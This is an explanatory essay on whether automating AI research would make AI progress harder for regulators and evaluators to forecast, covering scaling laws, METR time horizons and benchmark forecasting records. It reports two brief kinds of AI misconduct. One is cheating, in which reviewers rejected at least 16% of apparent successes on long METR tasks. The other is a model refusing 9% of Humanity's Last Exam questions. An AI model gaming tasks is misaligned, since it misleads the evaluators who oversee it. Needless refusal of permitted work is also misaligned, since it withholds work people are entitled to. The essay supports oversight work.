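# Would automating AI research make AI progress harder to forecast for those who oversee it?

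## What it would mean for AI progress to become less forecastable

AI research automation means AI systems doing work in AI research and development that people used to do. The work ranges from writing code to choosing which experiments deserve the computing time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, split it into four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing what comes out. AI did not enter all of these at once. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, people wrote code by hand until about 2023, then copied short snippets out of chatbots, and from 2025 worked with coding agents that write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time (Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the steps this way). By September 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code inside the companies that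 build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

This kind of automation is unusual because a better AI system can start work on its own successor almost immediately, while a better chip can be used only after years of manufacturing and construction. Many people expect that loop to make progress faster. Whether it also makes progress harder to predict is a separate question. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) call increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise" in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

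Overseers have the most to lose from such a surprise. An overseer here is anyone outside a development team who must judge AI progress or act on it, such as a regulator, legislator, government evaluator or independent auditor. Overseers need forecasts because their work is slow. A legislator who writes a capability threshold into a law has to guess how capable models will be when the law takes effect. Chan, Padarath and colleagues list other such decisions, including what companies should have to report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research.

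Defences can take longer still. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to patients one at a time. Governments would also have to decide when to step in. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A government with this capacity would still need some idea of what was coming to know when to use it.

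### How people measure progress

Developers get better models partly by spending more compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into training, and partly by finding better methods. Algorithmic efficiency captures the methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their example is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019: by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training needed to match its prediction error by a factor of 700. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that doubles its compute and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute. (Usage varies. Toner and colleagues apply the phrase to the efficiency part alone.)

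Those are inputs. The usual measure of outputs is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. Benchmarks become saturated when the best models all score near the top, because the test no longer tells them apart. A capabilities index is a way around this. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates how hard each benchmark is using the results of models that have taken several of them. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150. Anthropic runs an internal version, the AECI. According to a page of secondary notes headed *Epoch AI*, it draws mostly on the company's own benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

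A model can score high on the ECI and still not be competent at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the group's standard for an employee.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure called the task time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do tasks and times them, runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can run unattended, and AI agents are typically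 several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

Two further quantities concern research itself. Labour uplift is how many times more research work people get done with AI, and the pace of progress is the rate of capability gain relative to some earlier period. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to speed up a training script as much as people using Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold gain in uplift. This gain need not make AI progress 1.8 times faster, because research also needs compute and time for experiments to run. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cautions that more automation may even be needed just to keep the current pace going.

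### The predictability horizon

The predictability horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays within a stated error. It is unrelated to the task time horizon. Here we assume that the largest error an overseer can tolerate is one doubling of capability in either direction.

Suppose capability doubles every D months, and forecasters know the growth rate to within a fraction e. After t months they expect t/D doublings, and they may be wrong by up to e × t/D doublings. That error reaches one doubling when t = D/e. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and a growth rate known to within 20%, this takes 4.5/0.2, or about 22 months.

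Claude Opus 4.6 had a task time horizon of roughly 12 hours in early 2026. Starting from 12 hours, the central forecast is five doublings in 22 months, which gives a horizon of about ten working weeks. The horizon would be five weeks at the slow end of the range, with four doublings, and nineteen weeks at the fast end, with six. An overseer could plan around that spread, with some discomfort, but a year later the spread is much wider.

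If progress ran twice as fast with the same relative error, the doubling time would fall to 2.25 months and the horizon to about 11 months.

| Doubling time | Error in the growth rate | Predictability horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 20% | about 22 months |
| 2.25 months | 20% | about 11 months |
| 4.5 months | 40% | about 11 months |
| 2.25 months | 40% | about 6 months |

Faster progress alone therefore shortens the forecasting horizon in calendar time but not in units of progress. In both of the 20% cases, forecasters can see five doublings ahead. Legislatures and vaccine factories work on calendar time, so the shorter horizon matters to them, even if it might not matter to a theorist of technology.

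The numbers in the example are close to real ones. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's measure at around 135 days in 2025, or 4.4 months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives METR's later fit as 129 days with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, an error of about a fifth each way. An interval like that covers only the uncertainty in fitting a line to past data, assuming the line continues. Greenblatt's longer-run figure was 210 days. If someone had extrapolated at that rate and the doubling time turned out to be 135 days, their forecast would have been a full doubling too low after a little over a year.

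### Four things "less forecastable" can mean

In the simplest sense, AI progress becomes less forecastable when it speeds up, as in the case just worked through. Forecasters understand the process as well as before, but events happen sooner.

Progress can also become less forecastable because its path is more uncertain. In the table, doubling the relative error takes away as many months as doubling the speed, but the cause is ignorance about which path progress will take. Participants in the Georgetown workshop had several views of that path. In one, AI does a rising share of the research, the productivity boost grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and capabilities explode. In another, automation rises in the same way, but the scientific return is too small to keep progress compounding, so capabilities level off early. In a third, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the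 pace of everything else. All three can start with AI taking over some tasks and giving a modest boost, so early data do little to distinguish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this uncertainty creates "extreme planning challenges for policymakers and institutions".

A change in the pace of progress can also become harder to recognise once it has begun. If the doubling time drops from 4.5 months to 2.25 and overseers keep using the old rate, their forecast will be one doubling too low after 4.5 months. This can happen even if the new trend would be easy to forecast once they noticed it.

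The last meaning is that progress could become harder to forecast for people outside AI companies because they lack information that insiders have. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which progress accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. Staff with access to the training results might forecast the next six months quite well while a regulator could not. Of the four problems, disclosure could directly fix only this one. It would not address the speed of progress, and it would help with an uncertain path only if the companies themselves understood the path, which they may not.

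### From Good to Vinge

The idea that self-improving machines would put an end to prediction is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all human intellectual activities. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good doubted he could predict the designs of later machines, which would all be the work of ultraintelligent machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He was more willing to predict timing, and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

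In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had met this problem first, when their careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He also thought the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

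Yet Vinge predicted that the wall would arrive between 2005 and 2030, based on the remarkably steady improvement in computer hardware. He also named a sign that would count against the idea. If people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never come. So Vinge trusted trend lines to predict when the wall would arrive, but not what would come after it. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took a similar position in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 and expecting "a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" after that.

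Vinge argued that prediction fails because people cannot anticipate minds greater than their own. His argument does not cover the period before such minds exist, which is when today's overseers have to work. The intelligence explosion Good predicted is also less certain than he supposed. Cunningham and colleagues show that even fully automated research need not cause one if new ideas become harder to find fast enough or if a scarce input limits the feedback loop. A claim that automation is already making forecasts less reliable, or soon will, therefore needs an argument that does not depend on superhuman minds or an intelligence explosion.

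### The argument in five premises

Such an argument can run as follows.

1. AI progress has so far been forecastable from a few visible inputs.
2. Automating the research adds feedback that magnifies small uncertainties.
3. When the pace changes, the change shows in the data too late.
4. The instruments that overseers depend on wear out, or are out of their reach.
5. Better forecasting does not make up for these losses.

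The conclusion is that overseers' predictability horizon shrinks by more than speed alone would shrink it. The argument needs both its first and last premises. The other three are magnified uncertainty, late recognition and failing instruments. Each could shorten the horizon without the other two, so refuting one of them does not refute the conclusion.

Automation can make AI progress less forecastable only if progress was forecastable to begin with. The case that it was rests on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from the compute, data and parameters used to train it, and on trends in what models can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled around every 7 months for six years, and Toner and colleagues consider this trend unusually helpful for medium-term forecasts. But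 a smooth trend on software tasks may be a poor guide to the capabilities a regulator worries about.

How much the feedback affects forecasting depends on its strength. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that it is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in people, compute or other outside inputs, though it seems to be getting stronger. A weak feedback loop would add little uncertainty, and one that died out could conceivably leave progress slower and easier to predict than it is now.

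Recognition is difficult because the most telling evidence may come last. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering up to setting a research direction, and warn that data about the highest-ranked tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation. Their participants also had explanations ready for evidence against their views. When AI cannot do a task, one expert sees a lasting bottleneck, while another sees the next task to be automated.

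There is already some evidence that AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Since May 2026 METR has marked task time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, but that judgement depended partly on a small amount of supporting evidence that Anthropic was willing to share. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automated research are "getting harder to measure". Evaluators' access is also a problem. When METR (2026) assessed the later Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied on outside access to the model and some information that Anthropic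 chose to provide.

The fifth premise gets less attention than the others, and it may be the easiest to doubt. The same systems that speed up research could also improve forecasting, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues count forecasting among the defensive capabilities that could help institutions adapt. The argument holds only if those gains are smaller than the losses, or if they go mainly to the companies and leave overseers no better at forecasting.

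## How regular AI progress has been: scaling laws and capability trends

The case for the first premise, that AI progress has been forecastable from a few visible inputs, starts with how language models learn. During training a model repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss measures how bad the guesses are. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss L of a finished model with a formula of three terms:

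L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the added loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the added loss from limited training data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by training many small models and fitting the formula to their losses. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula also links loss to compute.

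Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the fit gives E = 1.7 and exponents of 0.3, and that a small model has a loss of 2.5, with each penalty contributing 0.4. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs a hundred times the compute. Each penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3, or about two, so the predicted loss is 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.1. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers it to 1.9.

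If the true exponents were 0.27, a tenth lower, the loss after both steps would be 1.93 instead of 1.90. Such errors have little effect on forecasts of loss because loss approaches a floor, whereas an error in the growth rate of the task time horizon compounds until the forecast is useless. Loss is so predictable partly because it doesn't change much. In this example, 10,000 times the compute lowers it by only 0.6.

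### The record on loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute increase. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The shape of the model hardly mattered; changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

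Based on its curves, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and increase the training data only 1.8 times. The large models of the next two years broadly followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The advice was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. They traced the earlier mistake partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly a model's adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan's team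 had used the same schedule for every run, which distorted the results of the shorter runs. The Chinchilla work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher had one or two, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Both teams found smooth curves. Kaplan's were a reasonable guide to what would happen if developers kept training models the same way, but they did not indicate that a better way existed.

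OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve with an irreducible term to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results. GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code was very close to the curve. The regularity also appears outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, researchers fitted a scaling law to small runs and then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. The predictions were off by at most 0.66%.

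Fitting a scaling law this accurate takes a lot of work. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size. With four combinations, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. When they repeated the fit on independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mostly because the estimates of irreducible loss varied so much. A company about to spend heavily on one training run has good reason to do hundreds of small runs first. Outsiders don't know the company's training recipe, and few have the compute for these runs.

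### From loss to abilities

Overseers want to know what a model will be able to do, but a loss of 1.9 does not correspond to any particular skill. OpenAI therefore also tried to predict GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, and the main miss was on the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI left out those 15 problems because the method needs smaller models that solve each problem at least occasionally. The method therefore cannot forecast abilities that first appear in the large model, which are the ones most likely to surprise a regulator. OpenAI wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and gave the example of a task on which bigger models had done steadily worse until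 GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Abilities are harder to predict than loss, even though the same model produces both. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traces much of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests work. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

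They measured how much different ways of scoring answers weaken the link between compute and performance, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability that models gave to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other options, the share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the link further.

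In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, improved predictably as loss fell. On others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then suddenly jumped. The trend on the same task could also differ between research groups. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a smooth curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, even though both had trained models on the same text. Some of the irregularity came from studying too narrow a range of models, and the researchers acknowledge that better techniques might remove more of it.

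Several papers from 2026 suggest that they were right about this:

- *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecasts an average score over many tasks in stages, from compute to the loss on each task's answers, and from there to accuracy. The prediction for a model left out of the fit was 0.3837, and the actual score was 0.3865. This was a small model, with less than a four-hundredth of Gopher's compute.
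- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of open models. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a conventional curve.
- Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read expert solutions and recorded how well they anticipated each step. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next move. This roughly halved the error in forecasting accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute.

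The gap in predictability between loss and abilities has therefore narrowed, but mostly for developers. Patel's method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, and the neural network needs scores and losses from earlier in training. Companies have this data for their own unreleased models, but an outside forecaster has it only if a company shares it. These forecasts of abilities also cover much shorter ranges than the 10,000-fold extrapolation of GPT-4's loss.

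In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used public data to estimate how high the best models score for a given amount of training compute, after any further training by their developers. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of models, then checked it against models from the following few months. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

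Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on a set of hard problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. On a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Newer models of the same size may have had more training data, so this isn't a comparison at equal compute. Still, anyone who had used size to predict how well small models could do at mathematics would have been badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the ceiling at any level of compute. Forecasters would learn of it when new models scored above the old curve.

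### Trends over calendar time

Most outside forecasts plot capability against release dates rather than against inputs. METR's task time horizon is the most widely used measure of capability in these forecasts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the set of tasks behind the original seven-month doubling time and refitted the trend. The table gives the results by starting date, with the last column calculated from the doubling time.

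| Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | old or new | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | old | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | new | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | old | 109 days | 10-fold |
| 2024 onwards | new | 89 days | 17-fold |

With either set of tasks, the trend is faster when the fit starts later. In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential curve fit the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. Growth since then has been so fast that a single doubling time no longer describes the whole period well.

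METR's estimates also depend on which tasks it uses. The new set has 228 tasks where the old one had 170, and more than twice as many that take people eight hours or longer. With the new tasks, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The change of tasks alone made progress since 2023 look noticeably faster. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Cheating is also a problem on long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours.

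A forecaster in January 2026 could have defended any row of this table, but projections from the slowest and fastest rows would have differed almost fivefold in time horizon by the end of the year. That gap is too wide for an overseer who wanted year-ahead forecasts to be accurate within a factor of two in either direction.

### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses this question using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Between these were curves that bend upwards more or less sharply, and a pair of separate straight lines, one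 for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers train them heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right.

A more flexible curve usually fits past data better, even when it predicts worse. Epoch AI therefore scored the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's error on later models. It then added the next model to the fit, predicted the remaining ones, and repeated this through the data. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who gets new results one at a time. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also dropped individual results to check whether the best-performing curve changed.

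Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and their line then rose two to three times as steeply as the line for other models. Only WeirdML showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and has no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other areas may have been steadier.

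Separate evidence points to reasoning as the cause. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any working. Under this restriction, models like GPT-5.5 have a time horizon of about three minutes, and time horizons have doubled only about once a year since 2019. That is much slower than METR's rate, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ.

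The curve that did best is awkward to use for prediction because it depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, and there were none before 2024. A forecaster could have drawn the second line only after the change had begun. Even with the later data, several of the curves that bend upwards did about as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate of growth. These curves give similar forecasts for six months out but very different ones for five years out.

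The first premise is true in a limited form. Developers could forecast loss very well, and outsiders could forecast broad capability fairly well while the trend held. But the trend changed pace at least once, while people still did most of the research, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that it would. The claim that automation makes forecasting worse has to be judged against this record, in which not everyone foresaw reasoning models.

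### What the regularities depend on

A scaling law holds for one training recipe. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 worked because the smaller models it was based on used the same methods as GPT-4. New methods require a new fit, and new training data can also break the link between loss and abilities. Lourie and colleagues (2026) treat loss as a reliable stand-in for ability only while the training data stay the same.

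A steady trend over calendar time also requires developers to keep adding compute and researchers to keep finding improvements at a steady rate, and neither is guaranteed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which started out as a small part of total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, developers can no longer multiply it so cheaply. The post therefore predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025.

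Changes in compute can also look like changes in research. Anthropic's Mythos model came out ahead of the company's own trend, and one of several possible explanations was an unusually large increase in training compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered this plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. Such a jump brings future progress forward and can't be repeated every few months.

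Automating AI research would probably change training recipes more often, so each scaling law would go out of date sooner. This may not matter much to developers, because AI agents are well suited to fitting new laws. The work involves running hundreds of small experiments and adjusting their settings, which is tedious but easy to check. Automation could even improve a company's internal forecasts, while outsiders would still be working from public results of older recipes.

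The steady supply of research effort is more vulnerable to automation. Until recently it depended on how many capable people companies could hire, and this number can't triple in a month. The amount of research AI systems do can jump whenever a better model arrives or a company gives them more computing time. Automation therefore makes it riskier for forecasters to assume that research will grow next year as it did last year.

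Automating research would affect compute the least, since chips and power stations would still take years to build. This is the main reply to the argument that forecasting must get worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts trends in compute among the few inputs with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware and large investments. Supply already seems tight. Todd reports that the price of computing had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If researchers need more compute to test more ideas, a shortage would slow automated research too, and growth would stay closer to a trend that outsiders can observe.

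How much this helps depends on how much of the growth comes from compute. Suppose compute grows fourfold and better methods triple algorithmic efficiency each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, or about 3.6 doublings, and compute accounts for two of them, or 56%. If automation doubled the pace of improvement in methods, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and effective compute 36-fold, or about 5.2 doublings. Compute would still account for two doublings, but that would be 39% of the growth.

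Outsiders also see compute mainly in total. They can count chips and data centres, but they often can't tell how much compute went into a particular model or how a company divided it between training and experiments. OpenAI, for example, published its forecast of GPT-4's loss without disclosing how much compute the model had used. If *METR Time Horizons* is right that costs rose no faster than before, the acceleration that began in 2024 did not depend on unusual growth in compute, and someone watching only chips and power stations would have missed it.

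## Why tests of AI were passed sooner than expected

Broad indices of AI capability have risen fairly smoothly, but scores on individual tests have often surprised forecasters. On three of the hardest tests, the best scores rose from below 10% to between 41% and 98% in less than two years.

| Test | First results | Mid-course | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 38% (by April 2026) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
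| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 53% (mid-2026) | 74.2% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest set, Tier 4, each condensing a few weeks of research into one problem. When Tier 4 came out, Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen* that fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

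Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, in early 2025. They kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed a low starting score. Claude Fable 5 later reached 53% despite refusing to answer 9% of the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which is also the source of the latest score on the Remote Labor Index.

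Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test of AI on 240 paid projects from the freelance market, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The score is the share of projects on which judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

Some of these gains came from changes to the tests. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models got up to 24 hours per project on the Remote Labor Index, and that a second AI agent criticised the work until the first one improved it. Some FrontierMath problems also contained mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the group corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a perfect model could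 have scored only 62% before the correction.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released the MATH test of competition problems, set up a contest for professional forecasters with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Two rows of the table compare their forecasts with the results reported in Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The other four rows show median forecasts from a survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI reviews in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

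| Test | Forecast for | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% |
| FrontierMath, without Tier 4 | end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |

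The MATH result was far outside what the 2021 forecasters thought likely. It came out on the day the question closed, so with a deadline one day earlier, their forecast would have looked much more accurate. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 50.3% result was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, four years early. Progress on recognising images altered to fool the model, however, was somewhat slower than forecasters expected.

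Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the following year, which were much more accurate. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their probabilities with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four misses aren't independent, because faster progress in general would raise all four scores.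 The participants also expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to develop faster than they did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

The 2025 survey is the best evidence on the other side. Its median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The participants were unusually open to the idea of fast progress, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so many participants could see the new method working and only had to guess how much it would raise scores in a year.

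The forecasters were less accurate on questions closer to a regulator's concerns. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. They also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

Forecasts were too low again in 2026. On 9 May, traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% that summer.

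Faster growth in compute doesn't seem to explain the earlier misses. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, underestimated progress on benchmarks while overestimating growth in compute. That suggests they underestimated how much developers would get out of the compute they had.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

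A benchmark score can shoot up while the ability behind it rises at a constant rate. A common statistical model of tests gives the probability of a correct answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the AI's ability and d is the difficulty of the problem, in the same units. An AI two units below the difficulty succeeds 12% of the time. One that matches the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time, and one two units above it 88%.

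Suppose AI ability rises by one unit every three months, starting four units below a test's difficulty. The first score is 2%, and six months later it is 12%. Over the next twelve months it climbs to 88%, then takes another six to reach 98%. Someone who watched only the scores would see AI fail almost every problem, then make a sudden breakthrough. The rise is sharpest when all the problems are about equally hard, as they may be in a test designed to be too hard for the best models. Scores rise more gradually on a test that mixes easy and hard problems.

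The choice of scale made a large difference when extrapolating scores on the Remote Labor Index. The record went from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. If it had kept gaining the same number of percentage points per month, it would have reached about 24% five months later. On the logistic scale, the same rise was two units, or a quarter of a unit a month, and five more months at that rate would have brought it to 39%. The actual score after those five months was 41.3%.

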